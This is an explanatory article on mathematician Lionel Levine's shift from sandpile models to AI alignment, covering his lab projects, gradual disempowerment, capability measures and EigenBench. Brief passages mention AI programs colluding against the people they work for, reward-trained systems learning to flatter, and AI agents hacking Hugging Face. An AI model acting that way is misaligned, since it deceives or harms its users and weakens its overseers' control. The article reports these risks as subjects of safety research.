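# Lionel Levine's turn from pure mathematics to AI alignment research

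## From sandpile models to AI safety: Levine's career

Lionel Levine is a professor of mathematics at Cornell University. He is known for his work in probability and combinatorics, especially on sandpile models, in which grains on a grid follow a simple rule and form elaborate patterns. Since at least 2023 he has also worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on the goals and values that people intend. He now tries to bring other mathematicians into the field.

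Levine received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 and was an associate professor at Cornell by 2017. He also held a von Neumann Fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, where he planned to work on particle systems with several interacting scales of time and length, proof systems, and computational complexity. According to his IAS profile, his research aims to understand "how and why large-scale patterns emerge from simple local ...". This describes his work in probability and also much of his AI work.

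### The abelian sandpile

The sandpile model starts with grains of sand on some of the squares of an infinite grid. A square with four or more grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. This can leave a neighbour with four or more grains, so one toppling can set off an avalanche. The process stops when every square holds three grains or fewer. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced the model in 1987 as a simplified version of systems that reach the edge of instability on their own.

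When several squares are unstable at once, the order in which they topple does not affect the final arrangement. Suppose square A has five grains and its neighbour B has four. If A topples first, A drops to one and B rises to five. B then topples, leaving two grains on A and one on B. If B topples first, B drops to zero and A rises to six. A then topples, leaving two grains on A and one on B. In both cases, each of the six squares around the pair gains one grain. This is why the model is called "abelian", the algebraist's word for operations whose order does not matter.

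The general proof compares two runs of topplings that start from the same pile but go in different orders. Suppose the first run has finished, and a square in the second run is about to become the first to topple more often than it did in the whole first run. Up to this point it has toppled exactly as often as in the first run, and its neighbours have toppled no more often than they did there. It has lost the same number of grains and gained no more, so it holds at most what it held when the first run ended, which is three or fewer grains, too few to topple. Therefore no square topples more often in the second run than in the first, and swapping the two runs shows that the counts are equal.

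For a slightly bigger case, start with sixteen grains on a single square. The centre topples four times, which puts four grains on each neighbour. Each neighbour topples once and returns one grain to the centre. The centre now holds four again and topples a last time. After nine topplings the pile is at rest:

```
0 0 1 0 0
0 2 1 2 0
1 1 0 1 1
0 2 1 2 0
0 0 1 0 0
```

With millions of grains instead of sixteen, the final picture is a patchwork of regions, each filled with its own repeating pattern, with smaller regions in the gaps between larger ones. Nobody could explain this structure for years, until Levine, Wesley Pegden and Charles Smart published an explanation in two papers, one in *Geometric and Functional Analysis* in 2016 and the other in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2017.

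Their route goes through the number of times each square topples. Write v(x) for that number at square x. The grains left on x at the end are then

final(x) = initial(x) − 4v(x) + (the sum of v over the four neighbours of x).

In the sixteen-grain pile, v is 5 at the centre and 1 at each neighbour, so the centre ends with 16 − 20 + 4 = 0. For a huge pile, v looks like a smooth curved surface from far away. But v takes only whole-number values, and no square may end with more than three grains. These constraints limit how the surface can bend. Levine, Pegden and Smart found that exactly which curvatures are possible on the square grid is described by an Apollonian circle packing, which is made by drawing circles that touch one another, fitting a new circle into each gap so that it touches the three around it, and repeating this forever. Each circle corresponds to one of the repeating patterns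 in the sandpile. A large part of the result's appeal is that there is no sign of circles in the toppling rule.

In 2010 Levine, Anne Fey and David Wilson also showed that two natural ways of finding the density at which a sandpile becomes critical give different answers. Physicists had taken for granted that the answers would agree, as a popular theory said they must. The first way is to drop grains into a finite box, let the surplus fall off the edge, and wait for the average to settle. On the square grid it settles at 17/8, or 2.125 grains per square. The second is to add grains where none can escape until the toppling never stops, which happens at about 2.1253 grains per square. The difference is tiny, but it means that an experimenter who measures one density has not measured the other.

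Much of Levine's later mathematics concerns activated random walk, a relative of the sandpile for which that agreement looks far more plausible. Its particles wander at random, but a particle can fall asleep and stay put until another lands on it and wakes it. Levine and Silvestri (2023) proposed a series of linked conjectures in *Universality Conjectures for Activated Random Walk* about how much the model's critical state depends on its details. In a 2024 paper, Levine and Feng Liang asked how many particles one must add to a ball-shaped region, letting it settle each time, before its state no longer depends on how it started. They proved that little more than one particle per site is enough, and conjectured that the dependence disappears abruptly at a specific, somewhat lower number. Hoffman, Johnson, Junge and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind for particles on a line segment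 in *Cutoff for activated random walk*.

### A second field

Levine was already speaking publicly about AI before those 2024 papers came out. On 5 December 2023 he gave a talk called *Math (education) for AI safety*, about mathematics students who will go on to become AI engineers. On 31 October 2024 he gave another, *Math for AI Safety*, at the Newton Institute in Cambridge, using activated random walk as the running example of what language models could and could not do in reasoning and coding.

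Most of Levine's AI work concerns language models. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, up to trillions of them, called weights. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which is a word or part of a word. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the piece that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to mathematicians, that today's chat systems are language models trained further to follow instructions.

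Alignment is hard partly because training is indirect. Developers choose the text and the penalty, and later the examples of good answers, but they do not write the weights by hand. They cannot look up what a finished system will aim at in situations its training never covered, so they have to infer it. Mathematicians have some practice in working out what a rule will do when nobody can follow every step.

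Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $342,645 to Cornell for Levine's research on AI alignment and safety, as part of its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. The grant is mid-sized compared with Open Philanthropy's other university grants on language models, which include $74,132 to the University of Minnesota for tests of legal skills and $596,200 to Yale for a study of persuasiveness.

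Levine also developed a Cornell course on the subject, Mathematics for AI Safety. The Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course of the same name, which the Fields Institute ran in Toronto in autumn 2026, refers students to his lecture notes and to those from similar courses by Roger Grosse at Toronto and Boaz Barak at Harvard. The Fields syllabus gives an idea of how much mathematics the subject now includes. It starts with forecasts of AI capability, then covers the theory of deep learning, the geometry of a network's internal activity, game theory between AI agents, and formal guarantees of safety.

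The instructor in Toronto, Yevgeny Liokumovich, made a similar move with help from PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, since renamed Principles of Intelligence). The organisation pairs researchers from other disciplines, who typically have a doctorate or are close to one, with mentors in AI alignment. Liokumovich was a fellow in its 2024 summer programme in London, where he worked on the statistics of models with many equivalent settings of their weights. In its own review of that summer, PIBBSS judged that he might not have changed direction without its help.

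For people at an earlier stage, Levine recommends MATS, a ten-week fellowship in Berkeley that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Its autumn 2026 session ran from 28 September to 4 December. MATS has a theory track as well as empirical and policy tracks, accepts mathematicians, and does not require experience in AI safety. Such programmes matter to Levine's project because a mathematics department rarely has a second person who can supervise a thesis on alignment.

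### The Cornell lab

Levine does AI research at Cornell through Math+AI @ Cornell, a laboratory of small groups that mix undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and faculty. Eleven groups ran in spring 2026, and Levine mentored four of them, more than anyone else. His groups mostly study the goals of AI systems, or what people reward those systems for, while the others lean towards automated proof and scientific computing.

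The group on measuring AI motivations, which he ran with Chuwen Wang, starts from the fact that an agent trained on a reward need not be motivated by that reward. For example, a program trained to collect coins in a game where the coin always lies at the right-hand end may have learned to seek coins or only to run right. Its training score is the same either way, but moving the coin to the middle would show which it had learned. The group wants to define "motivation" through such comparisons, using either the smallest change to the environment that alters the program's behaviour or the smallest change to its training that does. Both definitions treat the program as a black box, so a researcher could in principle apply the first to a commercial system without access to its weights. The second requires retraining, which outsiders can seldom do with the largest models. A black-box test also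 can't distinguish between two motives that produce the same behaviour in every environment anyone has tried.

Levine and Uday Tyagi led a group that used facial expressions as a training signal. Developers commonly train a chat system against a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and they usually build the reward model from people's stated preferences. The group planned to build it from software that recognises emotions in faces. Faces supply a steady stream of reactions without anyone filling in a form, but a system tuned to produce pleased faces could learn to flatter.

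A third group, with Alaa Daffalla and Mahdi Asgari, studied benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI companies compete. The students looked at the incentives that lead companies to pursue some tests and ignore others, and at the side effects of tuning a model to score well. They also set out to design a public leaderboard showing how well models fit different value systems. It would be based on EigenBench, a method by Levine and co-authors in which language models judge one another.

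The remaining project, with Suvadip Sana, is the closest to Levine's older mathematics. Some language models, most famously BERT, learn to fill in a hidden word anywhere in a text. If one randomly chosen word in a text of fixed length is hidden, the model can draw a replacement that suits the rest. Repeating this step gradually changes the text. Physicists have used the same scheme, called Glauber dynamics, to simulate magnets since the 1960s, with atoms in place of words.

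A temperature setting controls how often the process chooses less likely replacement words. If the model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, halving the temperature squares both numbers before rescaling them, which raises the likelier word's probability to about 0.94. At low temperature the process gets stuck in texts where every single-word change makes things worse, even if changing three words together would make them better. The Cornell group set out to study whether there is a critical temperature at which the behaviour changes sharply, as there is in a magnet. It also planned to bias the process towards texts that a reward model scores highly, hoping that the texts it settles on would reveal the reward model's biases. The process is more complicated than a magnet, in which a single energy function generates all the local rules. BERT supplies only the local rules,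 and these may not be consistent with a single distribution over texts, so there is no ready formula for the long-run behaviour.

Levine has continued to do mathematics alongside his work on AI. His two 2024 papers on activated random walk appeared after he had begun to speak on AI safety, and *Stationary activated random walk* (2026) cites both. But his effort has clearly shifted toward AI. All four of his spring 2026 groups were about AI, and that July he opened the MAIS repository, a public collection of open problems in AI safety. When he announced it online, one reader replied that they remembered his name from their high school research on chip-firing, which is what combinatorialists call the sandpile.

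## Levine's views on AI risk, AI progress and the role of mathematicians

Levine gave his fullest account of why he works on AI safety in his September 2026 invitation to mathematicians. AI systems can now take part in mathematical research, and he distinguishes three stances a mathematician can take towards them.

The artisanal mathematician does mathematics by and for people, and values a proof for its beauty and the understanding it gives. Nearly all mathematics was like this until very recently. The industrial mathematician uses AI as a collaborator, often to produce a formal proof that a computer can check. The civic mathematician chooses problems for their benefit to communities beyond mathematics. Levine picked the first two names for their mixed connotations. "Artisanal" suggests skilled craft but also quaintness, while "industrial" suggests efficiency but also a lack of soul. The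 same person can take all three stances. Levine describes the invitation as civic in orientation and, because he wrote it with AI systems, industrial in method.

Civic mathematicians differ from applied mathematicians mainly in how they choose problems. An applied mathematician may take an engineering problem as given, while a civic mathematician recognises that solving it may not help anyone and looks for the problems where a solution would help most.

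Levine's position draws on a well-known essay in which the geometer William Thurston asked what the purpose of the mathematical profession is and answered that mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. Levine adds that this understanding has consequences far outside the profession, because mathematics students become AI engineers, who use theorems as tools and definitions as the language for describing what they build. His argument requires only that some choices of problem predictably matter more than others, so one could accept it and still doubt that a topologist is responsible for what an engineer does with a theorem thirty years later.

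Industrial mathematics is already unsettling the profession. An academic mathematician started *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, by describing colleagues alarmed by daily news of amateurs getting career-defining proofs from AI. Another participant thought that strong professionals using AI were still producing the most important results. If proofs are becoming easier to get, it matters more which theorems people ask for, which helps Levine's case. But easier proofs also raise the question of why he should recruit mathematicians to prove safety theorems instead of leaving those to AI as well.

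### Where mathematicians come in

Levine divides the work of producing an AI system into five stages: people define the behaviour they want, measure it, train the system, test it, and deploy it. His example is a tool for proving inequalities. Given some hypotheses and a proposed inequality, it should return either a proof that a computer can check or the answer "unknown".

Each early stage can go wrong in a way that only shows up later. A gap in the definition might let the tool return a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A gap in the measurement might give the tool a high pass rate only because the benchmark is full of short template problems. The tool might also fail when a denominator is zero because such cases were rare in training, or pass its final test only because the test examples reuse tricks from the training examples.

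Machine learning researchers mostly work on training and testing, and engineers on deployment. Levine wants mathematicians, philosophers, economists and others to supply the definitions and measurements. Social media is a familiar example of what happens when these are wrong. A company may intend its recommendation system to benefit users, but if it leaves "benefit" undefined and measures time spent on the platform, content that makes people angry or addicted can score very well.

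This problem remains even when a machine can prove theorems, because a computer can check that a proof establishes a statement, but somebody still has to judge whether the statement captures what people wanted. AI may eventually help with that judgment too, though relying on it for this would be an example of the delegation that worries Levine most.

### Gradual disempowerment

Levine counts gradual disempowerment among the most alarming risks from powerful AI. People could lose influence over their institutions by delegating step by step to AI they do not understand, even if no AI rebels.

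The first is competition. Suppose a trading bot earns more than a human trader, although even its creators can't explain why. A firm that uses the bot will outcompete one that insists on understanding its trades. Eventually, only the firms that delegated their trading to bots will remain.

The second trend concerns large institutions, which Levine argues stay roughly in line with human interests for now because they are made of humans. An army needs soldiers who will follow its orders, and a ministry needs officials who will carry out its policy, so both have to stay within what those people will tolerate. If AI agents did most of the work in companies, states and militaries, that constraint would weaken, and the institutions' goals could drift away from what people value. The first trend contributes to the second, since people who no longer understand how an institution works are less able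 to notice the drift.

The second trend is more debatable than the first. Institutions full of humans have often acted terribly, and staff are not the only constraint on them, since laws, voters and customers also constrain them. So it matters how much of the present alignment comes from employees. The argument can hold even if only part of it does, because people also enforce laws and run elections, and their work could be delegated too.

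Levine then asks what a safe AI system would look like, and names three properties at three different scales.

An AI is legible to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally. Current systems are mostly not legible. Researchers learn about their reasoning mainly from the chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working on a problem. Researchers relied on such transcripts when they investigated the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so the chain of thought may be becoming less informative.

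An AI is steerable to the extent that simple interventions while it runs change its behaviour predictably. The current technique is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the values inside the network. Levine's example is the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table ...". If adding a certain list makes "are" more likely relative to "is", that list steers towards the plural. He describes the technique as often brittle and unreliable. Steering towards honesty is presumably much harder than steering towards a plural verb.

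Cooperativeness is a property of a whole society of people and AIs, and means that their interactions produce broadly good outcomes for humanity. It doesn't follow from the other two properties, because competing firms that each understand and control their own AI perfectly could still drive one another into a race that harms everybody. It also isn't enough for the AIs to cooperate with each other. Levine points out that programs able to read each other's source code could cooperate where people would not, but could also collude against the people they work for.

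He calls the three terms "intentionally dry". He thinks mathematicians could, with great effort, define and measure them, and engineers could then train and test for them. Many safety researchers feel that something essential is missing from the list, and use words such as "love" and "soul". Levine doesn't dismiss these words, and in a footnote he asks whether trying to engineer a soul is any more hubristic than trying to build superhuman minds. He suggests there that it may be safest not to build such minds until a proper science of AI exists. He also notes a bill in the UK House of Commons to ban superintelligence, and an announcement of another in the US Congress.

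This recommendation is much stronger than anything in the main text, but it fits the research programme reasonably well, because if the world should wait for a science of AI, somebody has to develop that science. However, a better understanding of neural networks could also help companies build stronger ones.

People raised this and other objections in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, where Levine also announced his collection of open problems. One commenter argued that mathematics has so far mostly made the situation worse by advancing capabilities. Another thought that many open problems in alignment are either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. The original poster was more concerned that leading mathematicians were leaving for AI companies without having heard the basic arguments about extinction risk, and thought it would be far easier to persuade many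 of them not to go than to turn them into alignment researchers.

A mathematician who believes Levine's account of the risk could work on his problems, campaign for a ban, or join an AI company to work on safety. Jacob Tsimerman, whom Levine thanks for inspiring conversations, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and went to OpenAI to work on safety. The civic stance, that mathematicians should look for where they can do the most good, is compatible with all three options because it doesn't specify where that is.

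### From students to research problems

Levine's emphasis has changed over three years. In December 2023 he spoke to people who teach undergraduate mathematics and asked how to get students, especially those going into technology careers, to think hard about the ethics of AI. He promised mostly questions and asked the audience to come prepared to debate. In his October 2024 talk, which included tests of language models on activated random walk, he asked what mathematicians themselves could contribute and highlighted research directions that might help align later systems. The 2026 invitation contains specific problems for readers to solve.

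He has also become more willing to state the danger as his own view. In both talk abstracts, he refers to the great peril that "many believe" AI holds, but he begins the 2026 abstract by stating, without attributing the view to others, that AI "threatens to outrun human understanding and control".

Levine also seems to have become more confident that people can stop AI. In 2023 he wrote that "Tech progress may be inevitable, but it is also path-dependent", and in 2026 that "Technological progress is a human choice, not a law of nature". The change is smaller than these quotations suggest, because the earlier abstract also traced technology back to the choices of individual people. But if progress is a choice, people can consider stopping it rather than only trying to influence its direction.

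### How fast AI is improving

Levine cites time horizons as evidence of AI progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. To estimate it, researchers time people on many tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, and find the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. A system with a sixteen-hour horizon therefore fails about half of the tasks that take a person sixteen hours, so the figure doesn't mean that it can work reliably for that long.

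Levine uses the measure as a stand-in for agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, until someone finds a proper definition. He reports that the horizon on software tasks rose from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours by May 2026. The long-run trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which put the doubling time at 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026).

Progress has been faster since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gave a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models. The 27 hours isn't directly comparable with the sixteen from May, because it comes from a new and harder set of tasks. At the newer doubling time, sixteen hours would have grown to about fifty in six months, so the two figures don't lie on a single curve.

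How well the horizon describes ordinary work is less certain. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test tasks are "cleaner" than most real jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score. METR's November update therefore added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

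The most severe criticism comes from the writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam looked at the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, and compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. However, a benchmark and a company's records of its own work do not measure quite the same thing.

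For gradual disempowerment, the difference between checkable and messy work probably matters more than the headline number. Competition forces delegation only where AI does better, and firms can see this soonest where success is easy to score. A firm can check a trading bot's profit every day, but there is no equivalent measure for running a ministry. This evidence suggests that Levine's first trend will be well advanced in trading and software before it reaches most of government.

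Mathematics is near the checkable end. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that the research group Epoch AI developed with more than 70 mathematicians. Its top tier has 50 problems written as short research projects. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that a system of AI agents, with no limit on computing, solved 23 of the 48 non-public problems in this tier. Epoch AI had expected that some of these problems might resist AI for decades. The people who pay for a benchmark may also have an interest in its results. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), OpenAI financed FrontierMath and had access to nearly all its problems and solutions, with only a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch AI kept back 50 problems for independent testing.

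### A Definition of AGI

Time horizons measure the length of the tasks an AI can do, but not the range of its abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which Levine wrote with 32 co-authors, tries to measure that range. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper's positions are those of the group, which includes both the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

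To make this measurable, they borrow from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The paper arrives at ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total, so a score of 100% means AGI.

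| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 2% | 4% |
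| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with points of their own. Mathematics has five parts worth two points each, and GPT-4 earned four of the ten points: two for arithmetic, one each for algebra and probability, and none for geometry or calculus. Some abilities have parts with unequal weights. Within reasoning, induction is worth four points and planning only one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than supplying a fixed dataset, so anyone can grade a system and others can dispute the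 grade. Both totals are from October 2025, and they are more useful for understanding how the test is structured than for judging the best systems of late 2026.

The paper compares AI systems with an educated adult, not an expert, so GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics, and a system that solves research problems could score no higher. GPT-5's weakest area is long-term storage, where a typical task is to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day. The paper argues that developers hide this weakness by letting models reread very long texts, which is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

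The authors say they weighted the abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Calculations from their table show that doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises GPT-5's score from 57% to 66% and GPT-4's from 27% to 35%. Doubling the weight of the three memory abilities instead lowers the scores to 50% and 25%. GPT-5 stays far ahead either way, so the finding of rapid progress is robust, but the distance left to 100% depends on the weights.

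Adding the scores at all is harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine, which is limited by its weakest part. If that's right, a sum is the wrong formula. Multiplying the ten scores would give both models zero, because neither can store new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this, saying that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia. They sensibly recommend publishing all ten scores with the total, though a single percentage is much easier to quote.

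The choice of abilities also affects the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten to a list of sixteen by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. McGrew counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while the AGI definition counts them as two, which doubles their share of the total. A different measure based on the same theory, in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), gives half the weight to sensorimotor skill, so a perfect mind without a body could reach only 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

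Applying human categories to machines at all raises a deeper problem. The theory describes which abilities go together in people. Somebody who can do calculus can nearly always remember yesterday's conversation, but GPT-5 gets full marks for calculus and none for that kind of memory. The authors call such a profile "jagged" and treat the gaps as defects. A sceptic could answer that the gaps show the human categories don't fit machines. The authors' main defence is that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nowhere else to start. They also test many narrow abilities separately, to catch systems that use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. The ten scores are therefore useful for comparing machines with people, but they don't show that machine intelligence divides into those ten parts.

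*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the definition some credit for taking its categories from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise. This is a little generous, since McGrew, one of the definition's 33 authors, helped to build the theory. The paper also objects that the weights, the adaptation of human tests and the rule for combining scores are all still discretionary, and that the definition leaves unclear whether performing when prompted is enough.

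That ambiguity matters because Levine's concerns are largely about agents that act on their own. The AGI paper also distinguishes AGI from "replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. Gradual disempowerment requires neither AGI nor replacement AI. The trading bot in Levine's example could score close to zero on all ten abilities and still push human traders out of the market.

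## Measuring the beliefs and values of language models

Levine asks mathematicians to supply definitions and measurements, and two of his papers try to do this for language models. He and Rowan Hess worked out how to measure the inconsistency of a set of beliefs. With four other Cornell colleagues, he built EigenBench, which scores models on how well their behaviour fits a written set of values.

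### Coherent beliefs

In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) call a set of estimates coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 50% chance that it will stay dry, the estimates are incoherent. They add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong.

Incoherence can cost money. This forecaster should be willing to pay 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. The pair costs $1.20 and pays $1 whatever the weather, so the forecaster is sure to lose 20 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book.

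Contradictions are harder to spot when there are more events. Suppose someone estimates the chance of warm weather at 80%, of rain at 70%, and of both at 30%. Any two of these estimates are consistent, but all three imply a 120% chance that it will be warm or rainy. The coherent estimates for these three events fill a tetrahedron, and each of its four faces corresponds to an inequality that the estimates must satisfy. Hess and Levine describe the faces of the corresponding shape for any finite list of events, so a bookmaker knows exactly which inequalities to check to rule out a Dutch book.

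They measure incoherence as the distance from the given estimates to the nearest coherent ones. If distance means the sum of squared differences, the nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.5 is 0.6 and 0.4, and the incoherence is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Now score both forecasts by their squared distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

| Forecast (rain, dry) | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
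|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The corrected forecast does better by 0.02 in both cases, which is exactly the incoherence. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the coherent pairs lie on a straight line that also contains both possible outcomes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the correction moves the forecast to that line at a right angle.

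Joel Predd and colleagues proved a general version in 2009. It covers every proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that forecasters minimise on average by reporting what they believe. Each rule has a matching measure of distance. A forecast's incoherence is its distance from the nearest coherent forecast, and moving there reduces the penalty by at least that much, whatever the outcome. A coherent forecast can still be inaccurate, such as a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of dry weather in a desert.

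The choice of distance can greatly change the corrected estimates. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and the original estimates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.99. The distance that matches the logarithmic penalty is the binary Kullback-Leibler divergence, p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) for each event, where q is the original estimate and p the corrected one. This distance gives corrected estimates of 0.01, 0.11 and 0.89. Swapping p and q gives 0.04, 0.30 and 0.66. Hess and Levine recommend the original formula for people correcting their own forecasts before they are scored logarithmically, and the swapped one for merging independent sources. If each source reports how often it saw an event in its own trials, the swapped formula, weighted by the number of trials, yields the probabilities that make the reports most likely.

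### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Language models sometimes repeat false statements from their prompts even when their internal state contains better information. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed reading a model's beliefs from that internal state instead of from its answers. As a network processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues train the probe on pairs of opposite claims, without labels for which claim is true, by minimising

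(q(E) + q(not E) − 1)² + (the smaller of q(E) and q(not E))².

The first term penalises incoherence, and Hess and Levine show that it is a special case of their measure. The second rewards decisiveness, because without it a probe that assigned 0.5 to every claim would score perfectly.

Hess and Levine propose training several probes at once on different layers of the network, using several phrasings of each claim as well as logically related claims. The probability of "A or B" would then have to fit those of A, B and "A and B". The proposal rests on the hypothesis that a model's beliefs, when it has any, come from a bundle of internal rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. If the probes nearly agree with a single probability distribution, one might say that the model has beliefs about those claims. If they don't, the model may have no beliefs about them, or the probes may have missed the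 right rules.

Decisiveness is awkward to combine with this idea. As Hess and Levine note, 50% is a good belief about a coin flip, yet the second term penalises it more than any other coherent answer. They suggest several replacements, such as penalising the entropy, or spread, of the distribution that the probes imply. Using the Kullback-Leibler distance may make the term unnecessary, because random noise in a probe produces less incoherence when its answers are close to 0 or 1. However, all of these options still push the probe towards certainty.

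The paper tests its ideas on guessing a missing letter, as in EM\*IL, and doesn't apply them to a language model. One rule predicts the letter from the two before it and another from the two after it, using counts from a list of 10,000 common English words. Each rule is coherent on its own, but they disagree. For the letter A, the first gives a probability of 0.16 and the second 0.32, and the merged estimates range from 0.24 to 0.31 depending on the method. Over all five-letter words in the list, the merged forecast ranked the right letter first about 34% of the time with the Kullback-Leibler distance and 33% with the swapped version. Hess and Levine give no success rate for either rule alone, so the test shows that the merged forecast can be computed but not how much merging helps.

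In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues raised a more fundamental objection to the original probes, which is that things other than beliefs can be coherent. Any feature that is on for a claim and off for its opposite gets a perfect score, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

Adding related claims would remove many, but not all, of these impostors. An arbitrary feature will usually break the rules for "and" and "or", but the facts of a consistent novel obey every law of probability, and so do the opinions of a consistent person whom the model is imitating. A coherence test therefore can't distinguish a probe that has found what the model takes to be true from one that has found what the model expects Sherlock Holmes to say. To separate them, researchers need other evidence, such as claims whose truth they already know.

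### How EigenBench works

Values are harder to check than beliefs because there may be no right answer. For example, one person may see kindness in behavior that another sees as fawning. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) therefore have language models judge one another, each using its own reading of the criteria, and combine the judgments into a consensus.

The method uses a group of models, a set of scenarios, and a constitution, which is a list of criteria describing the values to be measured. The constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, including whether an answer shows real care or only a performance of it. Two models answer a scenario, usually a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit. A judge from the same group of models writes a reflection on each answer, then picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from their conference slides, Chang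 and colleagues asked how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked, Grok 4 gave a more hopeful answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet judged Grok's answer more compassionate.

The models that answer are never shown the constitution, and the judge isn't told which models wrote the answers. Every judge compares each pair of answers in both orders. If it picks the first answer both times, or the second both times, the result counts as a tie. Small models can be very sensitive to order. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the first answer both times in 42% of pairs, which the separate reflection step reduced to 24%.

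Next, Chang and colleagues fit a Bradley-Terry-Davidson model, a standard way of turning wins, losses and ties into strengths. Write s(i, j) for the strength of model j in the eyes of judge i. When judge i compares j with k, the chances of a win for j, a win for k and a tie are proportional to

s(i, j), s(i, k) and λ(i) × √(s(i, j) × s(i, k)),

where λ(i) is the judge's tendency to declare ties. With strengths of 4 and 1 and λ = 1, the three numbers are 4, 1 and 2, so the chances are 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7.

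The logarithm of each strength s(i, j) is the dot product of a "lens" vector for the judge and a "disposition" vector for the model that answered, so judges can weigh aspects of kindness differently. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures. The group judged the Martin Luther King persona kindest and the Lenin and Nietzsche personas least kind. The lenses ranged from those of secular figures such as Richard Feynman to those of religious figures such as Pope Francis, although every judge had the same constitution.

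The strengths then give a trust matrix T. Its entry T(i, j) is the probability that judge i would pick model j's answer as the best of the whole group, with a coin flip to settle ties between two. Each row adds up to 1. For two models, A and B, it might be:

```
           trust in A   trust in B
judge A       0.6          0.4
judge B       0.3          0.7
```

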